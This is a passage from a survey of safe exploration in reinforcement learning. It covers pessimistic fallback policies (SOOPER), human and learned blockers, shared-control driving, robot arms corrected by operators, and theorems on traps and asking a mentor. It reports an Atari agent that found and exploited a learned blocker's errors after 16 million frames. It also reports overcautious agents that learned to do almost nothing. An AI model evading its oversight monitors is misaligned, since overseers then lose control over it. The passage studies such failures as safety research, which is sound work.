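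Suppose the delivery robot may spend at most 5 time steps per trip in the strip beside the stairs and has already used 2. It proposes to continue along the strip. The model predicts that, if the fallback policy took over after this move, it would need another 1.5 time steps on average to get the robot out. The disagreement among the networks adds up to 0.4 along the way, and κ is 5. Ignoring the discount, Φ is 2 + 1.5 + 5 × 0.4 = 5.5, which is over the limit of 5 time steps, so the fallback policy takes over. Some weeks later, the robot has more data about the corridor and the disagreement has shrunk to 0.1. For the same move in the same place, Φ is now 2 + 1.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 4, so the robot goes ahead.

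The robot takes an action of its own only if even the pessimistic cost of handing over to the fallback policy immediately afterwards is within the limit. This lets it visit places that the fallback policy would avoid, as long as it can come back without exceeding the limit.

SOOPER trains the agent's policy on simulated episodes inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. An episode ends when the fallback policy would take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover whenever it can safely collect more reward by itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. This counteracts the main weakness of pessimism by sending the agent to gather the evidence that will later let it explore further.

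The paper proves two theorems about SOOPER. The first is that, with high probability, the average discounted cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The second concerns *regret*, the total reward the agent loses during training compared with the best permitted policy. Over N episodes, regret grows roughly in proportion to √N, multiplied by a factor that depends on how hard the environment is to learn. If that factor grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Some earlier methods with a safety guarantee first explored without regard to reward, so they guaranteed good performance only at the end of training.

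Both theorems rest on four assumptions. Random disturbances must follow a bell curve with the same spread at every time step. The environment's behaviour, the reward and the cost must change smoothly, with known limits on how fast. The environment's behaviour must also belong to a class of functions simple enough to generalise from limited data, with a known bound on its complexity. The fallback policy must meet the constraint in every environment consistent with what the engineers know at the start. The theorems also require the environment's true behaviour to stay within the model's error bounds throughout training.

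The researchers compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks, using five random seeds. The other methods were SAILR, the intervention method of Wagener and colleagues; CRPO, an algorithm for constrained problems with no safety guarantee during learning; and Primal-Dual, a standard penalty-weight method. All four started from the same policy, trained in a simulator that differed from the test environment. SOOPER's highest recorded average cost stayed within the limit on every task, and its final performance was at least as good as that of any other method that met the limit. It also stayed within the limit on a task where the agent saw only small grey images, and on a navigation task where the starting policy was learned entirely from two million recorded time steps.

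In a test on real hardware, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with its controller acting 60 times a second. Hitting a tyre at high speed carried a larger penalty than touching it gently, and leaving the arena also carried a penalty. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five runs, the car learned to earn about twice the fallback policy's reward and met the constraint throughout. The constraint also held in a repeat of the experiment with a fallback policy trained on 25,000 recorded time steps from the real car.

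In further experiments, SOOPER stayed safe with random errors of up to 0.25 added to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, although such errors break the assumption about disturbances. It also reached the best performance from three fallback policies that differed in caution. With a fallback policy that only braked, training was safe but slower, because braking does not show the agent where the goal is. On the cart-pole, performance was better with less pessimism, but SOOPER met the constraint more reliably with higher values of κ and lost little reward.

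This is the best evidence so far that a conservative start can work on a real machine, but the method limits average cost, so it does not rule out an occasional wreck. The paper lists stricter limits on particular states and learning without resets as future work. The race car was returned to a starting position after each episode, and a robot working in a building may have no such help.

### When caution stops learning

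Pessimism can also remove the information that the agent needs to improve. A policy learns from how the estimated cost changes when it changes its action. If the critic rates the whole landing as equally dangerous, the estimate stays the same when the robot moves away from the edge, so the robot cannot learn which direction is safer. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a simulated car that had to reach a goal among twenty hazards. The error in the critic's estimate of the direction and steepness of changes in cost was 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for a conservative one. A high penalty weight worsens the problem because it can lead the critic to rate nearly every action as unsafe.

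Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, concentrates the pessimism on unfamiliar actions. For each recorded action, it calculates how sensitive the critic's parameters are to that example. High sensitivity suggests that the critic has seen few similar cases. The method gives the pessimistic training term more weight for such actions, and doubles that weight if their estimated cost is above average. It then retrains the critic on the most uncertain examples, filling in their costs from similar cases that the critic is more confident about. This retraining stops unfamiliar areas from looking dangerous forever. The error in the car task fell to 0.10.

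The table gives the average cost and reward per episode in four of the six simulated tasks, over five runs.

| Task and cost limit | No safeguard: cost, reward | Ordinary critic: cost, reward | Conservative critic: cost, reward | Uncertain Safety Critic: cost, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, reach a goal (5) | 5.36, 8.74 | 5.65, 7.54 | 5.28, 8.65 | 5.05, 8.84 |
| Car, press a button, 8 hazards (5) | 9.50, 6.20 | 5.96, 5.12 | 5.57, 5.48 | 6.01, 6.38 |
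| Car, press a button, 14 hazards (5) | 10.30, 7.51 | 4.04, 2.48 | 6.49, 6.45 | 6.32, 7.69 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit (0.1) | 21.82, 5.71 | 0.32, 3.19 | 2.71, 4.13 | 0.20, 3.76 |

Bethell and colleagues report that their method reduces violations by about 40 per cent. Their example is the button task with eight hazards, where an agent with no safeguard had a cost of 9.50 and theirs had 6.01. The conservative critic had a slightly lower cost on the same task, but the new method's advantage was its higher reward. Its average cost was above the limit in all four tasks in the table, although it met the limit in the two tasks that the table leaves out. In ten test runs after training, the car that had to reach a goal had an average cost of 20.2, four times the limit, and the cost varied greatly between runs.

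The same tests also produced a clearly overcautious agent, though with the ordinary critic. On the button task with fourteen hazards, that agent had zero cost but a reward of only 0.11, compared with 8.51 for the Uncertain Safety Critic, apparently because it had learned to do almost nothing.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses excessive caution by using a separate policy to collect data. This policy favours actions whose reward might be high, and acts to reduce cost only when even an optimistic estimate of the cost exceeds the limit. This should help the agent become less cautious where caution is unnecessary, but it also treats doubtful actions as safe, which a conservative start is meant to prevent.

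The claim that early mistakes only reduce performance also assumes that the cautious choice is harmless. For the delivery robot it usually is, since the longer route only takes more time. But a robot that stops whenever it is unsure could block a fire exit, and a doctor who withholds every unproven treatment may let the patient get worse. In such cases the agent has no option it can safely prefer while it is ignorant, and pessimism about every action gives it no reason to choose one over another.

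### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Most of these methods relax as uncertainty falls, so they need a good measure of uncertainty from the start. In the switching-rule example, the robot handed over control because its networks disagreed by 0.4. If they had disagreed by only 0.1 on the first day because they had all made the same mistake, the robot would have continued along the stairs without having learned anything more.

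A single classifier can be overconfident in situations that its training data barely cover, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains several and bases its estimate on the most pessimistic of them. *SEVI* measures uncertainty with a single critic by training it to predict a range of possible risks instead of one number. A wide range indicates that the critic has little evidence about an action, and the recovery policy can then take over even if the estimated risk is low.

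Both approaches help only if the networks disagree, or the range widens, where the estimates are wrong. Engineers can check this by comparing predictions with what happened, and then correct the uncertainty estimates. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* suggests such a correction as a way to meet its requirement for reliable error bounds. But the comparison needs data from the situations being checked, and at the start of training engineers have only the data they collected beforehand.

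## Human intervention: a person blocks dangerous actions

A person watching the delivery robot can stop it on its first trip, without relying on the robot's own estimates of uncertainty. Even someone who has never seen the building knows that a child sitting on the landing matters more than a late parcel.

There is a strong case for relying on a person to block dangerous actions, because people can recognise harms that nobody has described to them, and can do so from the first step of training. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) argues that human intervention was then the only way to prevent every catastrophe while a model-free agent trained, because such an agent otherwise learns about dangers only by encountering them. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018)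 points out that a person can also anticipate when the agent is nearing danger early in training, when the agent has explored too little to do so itself.

### Blocking and replacing actions

In the method that Saunders and colleagues tested, a human overseer sees the agent's proposed action at every time step before it is carried out. If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its usual reward. The overseer decides what counts as catastrophic, and might let a car that is learning to drive go too slowly but stop it from hitting a pedestrian.

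The computer records each state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. A blocker then learns to imitate those decisions. Once it performs well on records not used in its training, it permanently replaces the person. The person therefore prevents dangerous actions before the blocker has any examples to learn from, and also provides those examples.

Saunders and colleagues tried this on three Atari video games and chose what would count as a catastrophe in each. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle too near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Two of the researchers oversaw play for 4.5 hours, with the games slowed down so that they could keep up. The blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. The researchers first set it to block anything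 remotely suspicious, then relaxed it until the agent could learn the game.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. At the lower rate, an agent training for a million frames would still die about a hundred times.

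The two perfect results came from games in which the researchers had deliberately chosen catastrophes that were simple to learn. A programmer could have written the Pong rule in one line of code. Still, the Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to agents with different designs, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### The blocker that failed after 16 million frames

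In Road Runner, an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level instead of moving on to the unfamiliar second level. An agent trained to maximise its score therefore has a reason to get past the blocker.

An early version of the blocker kept the death rate very low for most of the run, but after 16 million frames the rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The blocker presumably failed because this position looked different from those in its training examples.

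The agent found the blocker's errors by chance, without planning to deceive it. It tried many actions at random and learned to repeat the ones that the blocker wrongly allowed, because they earned more points. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for *adversarial examples*, inputs that a classifier gets wrong. An agent in training can therefore find and exploit a blocker's errors, as it does a safety critic's, so an error rate measured on old records may badly understate how often the blocker will fail later.

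The researchers reviewed the blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. But they fixed the blocker after the deaths had occurred, and a supervisor who had already left would not have noticed the first one.

### Why the blocker has to stay

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a large penalty for every catastrophic proposal would eventually teach an agent to avoid catastrophes without help. Their agents received the penalty but had no blocker after the initial period of human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best score an agent could achieve in an episode, so no score could make up for a catastrophe. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them.

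To find out why, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent *attempted* a catastrophe while the blocker was protecting it. They varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it chose actions at random according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one.

| Is the agent still learning? | How it chooses actions | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
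| Yes | at random | 0.012 |
| Yes | most probable action | 0.079 |
| No | at random | 0.003 |
| No | most probable action | 0 |

Random choice cannot be the main cause, since the attempts became more frequent when the researchers removed it and let learning continue. They became rarer only when learning stopped. The researchers conclude that the agent was forgetting the danger. While it plays safely, it gets no reminders of the penalty, and further updates to its network can erase what it learned. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

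Freezing the policy would prevent this forgetting, but it would also end online training. An agent that is still learning needs a safeguard even after it has behaved well for a long time.

### How long a person has to watch

A blocker needs a certain number of examples of catastrophic proposals, and the overseer has to sit through everything that happens between them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time required as

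C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Collecting the examples took little human time because the untrained agent proposed catastrophes so often. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid most of them, and ρ had risen to about 100,000. If the agent had behaved that well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples to teach one simple rule would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 eight-hour working days.

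A better-behaved agent therefore makes the overseer's examples rarer. Suppose the delivery robot makes two decisions a second and one proposal in 166 is dangerous. A supervisor watching in real time has to step in about every 83 seconds. If a warm start reduces the dangerous proposals to one in 100,000, the supervisor steps in about once every 14 hours. The robot is much safer, but the blocker learns slowly, and the supervisor must stay alert all day for something that may not happen.

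Some catastrophes are also far from where the agent starts. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from. The researchers estimate that overseeing the agent would take a person at least a year. They conclude that their method, as implemented, would not scale to more complex environments.

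They suggest several ways to reduce the person's work. A blocker that learns from fewer examples would lower N. An agent that sought out dangers early, while the person was there to block it, would lower ρ. An agent that only learned faster might increase the person's work, because it would stop proposing catastrophes sooner. The person could also rest while the agent was far from danger or in familiar places, an idea related to later theorems about agents that ask a mentor for help. But whatever decides when to call the person back must never miss a new kind of danger, so it must be almost as reliable as the blocker.

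Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues took up another of these suggestions in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019). Their agent first learned a model of its environment and used it to plan, while a person blocked dangerous actions for up to 1,000 steps. A blocker then took over. In a small grid world with fire, the agent had 7 catastrophes during training, compared with 54 for an agent that had a blocker but no model. On an island surrounded by water, the figures were 22 and 157. Planning accounts for some of this difference, since even without blockers, the agent that planned had 49 catastrophes in the grid world, compared with 162 for the one that didn't.

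The blocker trained on 1,000 steps of the planning agent's experience caught every dangerous action in the island examples that Prakash and colleagues had held out for testing, but the agent still ended up in the water 22 times. Most likely, the agent later reached situations unlike those in the test. The person should therefore not stop supervising until the blocker has also passed a stricter statistical test.

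### Sharing the controls of a car

In most later work, the agent acts without waiting for a person to approve each action, and the person takes control when something looks wrong. This is easier on the person and provides a demonstration of what to do, but the person may react only after the agent has made its mistake.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained an agent to drive a simulated car while a person at a steering wheel could press a paddle to take over. The agent received no reward for driving well and no penalty for collisions. It learned to prefer the person's actions to the ones they replaced, to vary its driving where the person did not object, and to need fewer interventions. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 time steps, and the person drove for 8,316 of those steps.

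The table compares this method, HACO, with three versions of standard algorithms. A violation is a collision with another vehicle or an obstacle. The rate per 1,000 steps is calculated from the reported totals.

| Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Per 1,000 steps | Success in tests | Violations per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% | 0.79 |
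| SAC with a fixed fine for collisions | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 82% | 0.73 |
| SAC with a penalty weight | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 73% | 0.72 |
| PPO with a penalty weight | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 11.6 | 51% | 1.18 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the totals, which differ by a factor of about 60 to almost 400. Most of the advantage over the two versions of SAC comes from the shorter training. Per time step, HACO had about half to a third as many collisions as they did. This comparison probably understates the person's effect at the beginning, because the other agents' averages include a long later period in which they had already learned to drive. Human guidance can protect the public by reducing the time the agent spends learning, as well as by stopping particular actions.

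The supervised car had about 30 collisions, even though a person had their hands on the wheel. Its final policy was about as safe as the SAC agents' policies and much less safe than a human driver, who averaged 0.16 violations per episode.

Two further experiments show how an agent can learn the wrong lesson from being rescued. When the researchers removed the penalty for interventions, the agent drove straight towards the edge of the road. In training, the person had always responded to this by taking over and driving well, so the agent's estimate of its own action included the results of the person's driving. Tested alone, the agent never reached its destination.

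When the researchers also tried a fixed penalty for every takeover, the car learned not to move at all. People react late, so the agent might already be steering back to safety when the person pressed the paddle, and the penalty would fall on the correction instead of the mistake. HACO therefore bases the penalty on the difference between the agent's action and the person's, so it is close to zero when both are steering the same way. Even so, the car learned to drive slowly and give way too often, because the person usually rescued it by braking.

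Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected number of failures during shared driving, with later failures discounted. Two of its terms add up to

(ε + κ)/(1 − γ),

where ε is the chance that the person's own action is unsafe and κ is the chance that the person fails to stop an unsafe one. Another term grows with the range of actions that the person tolerates. If ε and κ are both one in a thousand and γ is 0.99, these two terms alone come to 0.2. A guarantee based on human oversight can be only as good as the human.

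In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used the same approach to train a real wheeled delivery robot to drive along a corridor while avoiding obstacles and people, some of whom stepped suddenly into its path. The robot started with no driving experience and no reward function. It made a decision every 0.2 seconds, which a person with a joystick could override. Training took less than 15 minutes, including about 7 minutes of human supervision. In tests after training, the robot made all 20 emergency stops and got past a moving person in 18 of 20 attempts. These tests do not show how many collisions the supervisor prevented during training.

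### Robot arms and automated intervention

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies human intervention to robot arms that insert memory cards, assemble furniture and fit a timing belt. The system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The arm then practises while an operator watches and takes over with a hand-held controller if it gets stuck or is heading for a state it cannot recover from. The operator steps in often at first and less as the policy improves. On most tasks, the arm succeeded in all 100 test attempts after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and by then the operator no longer had to intervene.

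The corrections were essential for some tasks. Without them, the arm succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts to insert a memory card and never assembled a car dashboard, even with ten times as many demonstrations. Luo and colleagues advise operators not to keep guiding the arm all the way to success, because this makes the agent overestimate how well things will go, especially early in training.

On tasks that involved contact with objects, a conventional controller served as a safeguard alongside the operator. It limited the policy's commands many times a second, so that the arm could try random actions safely. Using both is sensible because a fixed rule can handle dangers that develop too fast for a person, such as excessive force, while the person can deal with dangers that nobody has written a rule for.

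According to *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the main demand on operators in this kind of training comes from robots that are safe but making no progress. The system learns from earlier recordings to detect when progress has stalled, and a recovery policy then takes over. Across five tasks, people controlled the robot for 14.6 per cent of time steps, compared with 34.3 per cent with HIL-SERL.

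The detector in UniIntervene stays fixed during online training, even though the robot's policy changes. *UniIntervene++* (October 2026) therefore learns when to intervene while the robot is learning its task. At each decision point, it chooses among three controllers: the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration, and a program that carries out the task's steps using estimated object positions. It receives a small penalty for using either form of help. It also periodically withholds help to test how well the policy performs alone, lengthening these trials after repeated successes and shortening them after a safety failure.

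*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 89.67 per cent on five real tasks, compared with 83.67 per cent for HIL-SERL. A person controlled the arm for 0.77 per cent of time steps, compared with 54.03 per cent under HIL-SERL. The robot still received assistance on 56.04 per cent of steps, but nearly all of it was automatic. On a ring-moving task, the robot's own policy was in control for about 36 per cent of the time at first and about 91 per cent by the end.

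A human operator outside the system can still override whichever controller is in charge. Lin and colleagues found that human takeovers happened mainly during early exploration, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. The part of the system that decides whether to intervene also has the least experience at that stage. They measured success and the operator's effort, so their results do not show whether the automated system prevents harm as reliably as a person would.

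### Speed, attention and foresight

A person can block a dangerous action only if they have time to judge it. If a supervisor needs 0.8 seconds to approve each proposal, as in Pong, a robot that makes two decisions a second has to slow down to one every 0.8 seconds. This works for Atari games, which can run at any speed, but not for tasks that involve falling objects. Even where slowing down is possible, it may make learning take impractically long. In HIL-SERL's hardest test of speed, a robot arm used a whip to knock a single block out of a tower. Live intervention would have been impractical, so Luo and colleagues gave the arm 30 demonstrations beforehand and made no corrections during training.

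Taking over afterwards lets the robot run at full speed, but the robot needs more room to stop. Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at 1 metre per second and needs 1 metre to stop. If the supervisor reacts in 0.8 seconds, the robot travels 1.8 metres before it stops. The takeover can itself be hazardous. In *PAKT* (2026), an operator holds down a button to pause the policy and guide the arm by hand. The system resets the arm's target position at that moment to avoid a sudden jump. *PAKT* acknowledges that this gives no formal guarantee about the maximum force the arm might exert.

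Li and colleagues also warn that frequent demands can exhaust a supervisor and lead to late or mistaken interventions. Their experiments lasted about an hour, and participants then rested for at least three. On that schedule, continuous oversight of a single robot would take at least four people. Automation reduces the operator's work but may not reduce the time spent watching. At UniIntervene++'s average rate, an operator would control the arm for about 28 seconds in an hour, but might have to watch for the whole hour to know when to take over.

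A person's intervention does not always mean that the latest action was bad. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and scored each action with a separate policy trained for that purpose. The actions at which people stepped in were hardly worse than the ones they let pass, but the robot's progress had levelled off or gone backwards over the preceding steps. The people's corrections were often poor too. A blocker trained to treat each intervention as a sign that the latest action was bad would therefore learn from misleading labels. The study covered ordinary handling tasks, though, and people may react sooner when they expect somebody to get hurt.

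Showing the supervisor what the robot is about to do can help with both late reactions and poor foresight. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave operators a headset that displayed the arm's planned path in the room, up to 1.5 seconds ahead, so that they could take over before a mistake. With five episodes of correction in each condition, one type of policy had an average success rate of 70.3 per cent, compared with 44.0 per cent for a standard method in which operators reacted to what they saw. The policy did not change while the operators were correcting it, so they did not have to deal with an agent whose behaviour kept shifting. The preview also shows only where the arm will go, so the operator still has to work out what will happen when it gets there.

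How much foresight a supervisor needs depends on the catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if changing course just beforehand will prevent it. In Pong, the paddle can avoid the forbidden zone by moving up just before reaching it, so the supervisor needs no skill at the game. But losing a point may result from an error hundreds of frames earlier that only a good player would have noticed. The researchers used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments and expect the method to be more useful for these.

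A supervisor has to stop the delivery robot before it is moving too fast to brake in time, when it may still look safe. If the robot leaves a parcel against a fire door, the parcel does no harm until there is a fire, and by then it is too late for the supervisor to block the action.

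## Whether an agent can be safe from the first step without prior knowledge

Every remedy so far gives the agent something it did not learn for itself online: records of past failures, a model, a fallback policy or a person's judgement. A short argument shows that an agent needs at least one of these, however clever it is.

### Two identical doors

Suppose the delivery robot comes to two closed doors that look alike. One leads to the loading bay, where it can earn rewards for as long as it runs. The other opens onto the staircase, where it would fall and never earn anything again. In a second building, the loading bay and staircase are swapped. The robot observes the same things in both buildings before it chooses, so it has to follow the same policy in both. If it takes the left-hand door with probability p, it falls with probability p in one building and 1 − p in the other, so in at least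 one building its chance of falling is 50 per cent or more.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version in which one action earns a reward of 1 at every step and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A policy that does well in this environment fails in one where the two actions are swapped. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because the agent has nothing to learn from until it has chosen. The robot could refuse to open either door, but it would have to know that standing still was safe, and it would never find the loading bay.

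Most theoretical work avoids the problem by making assumptions that remove it. Kosoy explains that these assumptions either rule out traps (states that permanently destroy the agent's prospects), as ergodicity does, or divide training into episodes and reset the agent after each one. Many algorithms designed under these assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an *asymptotically optimal* agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. For a capable agent, losing that ability would mean losing many others. Asymptotic optimality is a very low standard. It requires only that the agent eventually do as well as anyone could from wherever it has ended up, in every environment that a computer could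 simulate. A robot broken by a fall down the stairs meets this standard, since no policy would do any better from there.

The proof considers an agent that eventually stops trying some course of action, although it keeps getting the chance. Another environment could have looked the same so far, yet give the highest possible reward forever after one more try. The agent cannot rule this environment out, so to be optimal in every environment it has to keep trying everything. If one of the things it tries has a fixed chance of destroying it each time, the agent will eventually be destroyed. The theorem assumes that the true environment never offers nearly perfect rewards forever.

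An agent can avoid this result by giving up optimality. If it weighs the likely benefit of exploring against the likely loss, it may decide to stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. But its decision depends on the probabilities it started with, which are a form of prior knowledge.

### Small risks over many episodes

An agent with some help may be able to make each episode very safe, but the total risk also depends on the number of episodes. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 per episode, the chance of at least one in 10,000 episodes is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. Keeping the total chance at 1 per cent would require a risk of about 1 in a million per episode, or a tenth of that if the run were ten times as long.

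If an agent keeps learning indefinitely, any fixed risk of catastrophe per episode, however small, makes a catastrophe certain eventually. The risk has to fall, and quickly. If it is 1/(100k) in episode k, a catastrophe is still certain, because the sum of the risks grows without limit. A risk of 1/(100k²) falls fast enough to keep the chance of a catastrophe ever happening below 2 per cent.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build this accumulation into the agent's objective. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe during that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. Ordinary online learning adds the payoffs instead, and requires only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero.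 By that standard, an agent with an average loss of 1 in 10,000 per step performs very well.

### Asking a mentor

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent can ask a *mentor* (a person or trusted policy) to show what it would do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's chance of finishing the run without an accident minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality we can see whether an accident happened but not how likely it was.

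A mentor only has to behave safely, which is easier than recognising danger in the agent's proposals, as the supervisors in the previous section had to do. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that people may fail to see that a complicated series of actions is dangerous, even though they would never carry it out themselves. However, the agent has to know when to ask the mentor.

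To decide this, it needs some way of applying old advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that advice for a similar situation is nearly as good as advice for the present one. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a there. For any other situation x′, the assumption is that

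|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where L is a fixed number. Suppose L is 0.01 per metre and the mentor braked at a spot 10 centimetres away. If the robot brakes here too, its chance of avoiding catastrophe in this step is at most 0.001 lower than if it had asked.

An agent that asks its mentor at every step is as safe as the mentor but never becomes independent. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, there are environments where the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches 100 per cent as the run gets longer, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

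As a numerical example of the construction, let each situation be a random point between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. With L equal to 1, the other action can have a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, for an average of 1 in 40,000. Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections go without advice, and there the agent can only guess. It guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

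As the run gets longer, one can always use enough sections that most receive no advice, but few enough that wrong guesses remain dangerous. The agent fails even if it knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

The agent fails because the mentor's answers follow no pattern. It can succeed if it knows a simple enough class of rules that includes the mentor's policy. A common measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which each possible combination of answers matches some rule in the class. For example, rules of the form "brake if the stairs are closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes at the farther of two points but not at the nearer. The VC dimension of the coin-toss rules is 10,000 here, and it grows with the number of sections.

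Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both shrink to zero as the planned run gets longer. The result assumes a class with a finite VC dimension and situations drawn from distributions that are not too concentrated on particular points. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the proof needs a stricter measure of simplicity, the Littlestone dimension.

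The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule and lowers the weights of rules that contradict the mentor's answers. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, which limits how often it chooses wrongly. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has never taken in a sufficiently similar situation, which limits how dangerous each wrong choice can be. On the first step, the agent has no earlier answers to compare with, so it always asks and is therefore as safe as its mentor.

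This model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it does not count the harm when the agent reaches a worse position than the mentor would have. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lets the two run separately from the same start and compares their total rewards. If a robot goes through the wrong door on its first step, its loss under this comparison includes every reward that the mentor goes on to earn.

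Under similar assumptions, the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help still provably shrink to zero. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and is never reset, some actions are irreversible, and there may be infinitely many states. Local generalization now means that following the mentor's advice for a similar state must lead to nearly the same next-state probabilities as following the mentor's advice for the current state.

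### Starting with a safe policy

Other researchers replace the mentor with a safe policy that the agent has from the start. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent knows a policy whose average cost per episode is strictly below the limit. The agent runs only this policy until it has enough data to estimate costs reliably. It then chooses the policy with the highest plausible reward among those whose estimated cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, is within the limit. With high probability, every policy it uses from the first episode onwards meets the limit.

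A second algorithm in the same paper shows how much knowing a safe policy helps. Here the agent knows that a strictly safe policy exists and how far below the limit it stays, but not what the policy is. The guarantee weakens from zero violation to a total violation that stays below a fixed amount however long training lasts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this algorithm breaks the limit in its first episodes, and their total lets episodes under the limit offset episodes over it.

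Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) state in *DOPE* that an agent must know a safe policy in advance if the constraint must always hold. They found that Liu and colleagues' zero-violation algorithm was so pessimistic that it kept returning to the known policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm is equally pessimistic about cost, but it assumes the most favourable environment that fits the data and adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. In simulations of a ring of three states and of a media-streaming device, neither algorithm violated the constraint, and theirs lost much less reward.

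The time spent on the known policy depends on its *slack*, the difference between the limit and its cost. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, DOPE's proof allows for an initial phase of about

S² A H⁴ / slack²

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a problem with 20 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a slack of 4, that is half a million episodes. This is an upper limit, and a real run might need far fewer.

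The need for slack also makes these results a poor fit for catastrophes. They limit average cost, and the natural limit for a fatal fall is zero. No policy can have an average cost below zero, so there is no slack, and the agent would never leave its initial policy. A limit of one fall in 10,000 trips allows a slack of at most 0.0001, for which the formula gives an initial phase at least 1.6 billion times as long as with a slack of 4.

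Stradi and colleagues also published a guarantee of this kind in 2024. According to Plaut and colleagues, this guarantee and Liu and colleagues' zero-violation result both require a strictly safe policy, periodic resets and observable costs. The safety theorem in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* likewise assumes a safe fallback policy and training in episodes.

### Reasoning about possible environments

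A Bayesian agent has a list of environments it might be in, gives each a probability and revises these probabilities as it gathers data. Kosoy adds an advisor to whom the agent can *delegate* an action. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of choosing the best action. Each hypothesis on the agent's list describes both an environment and how the advisor would behave in it.

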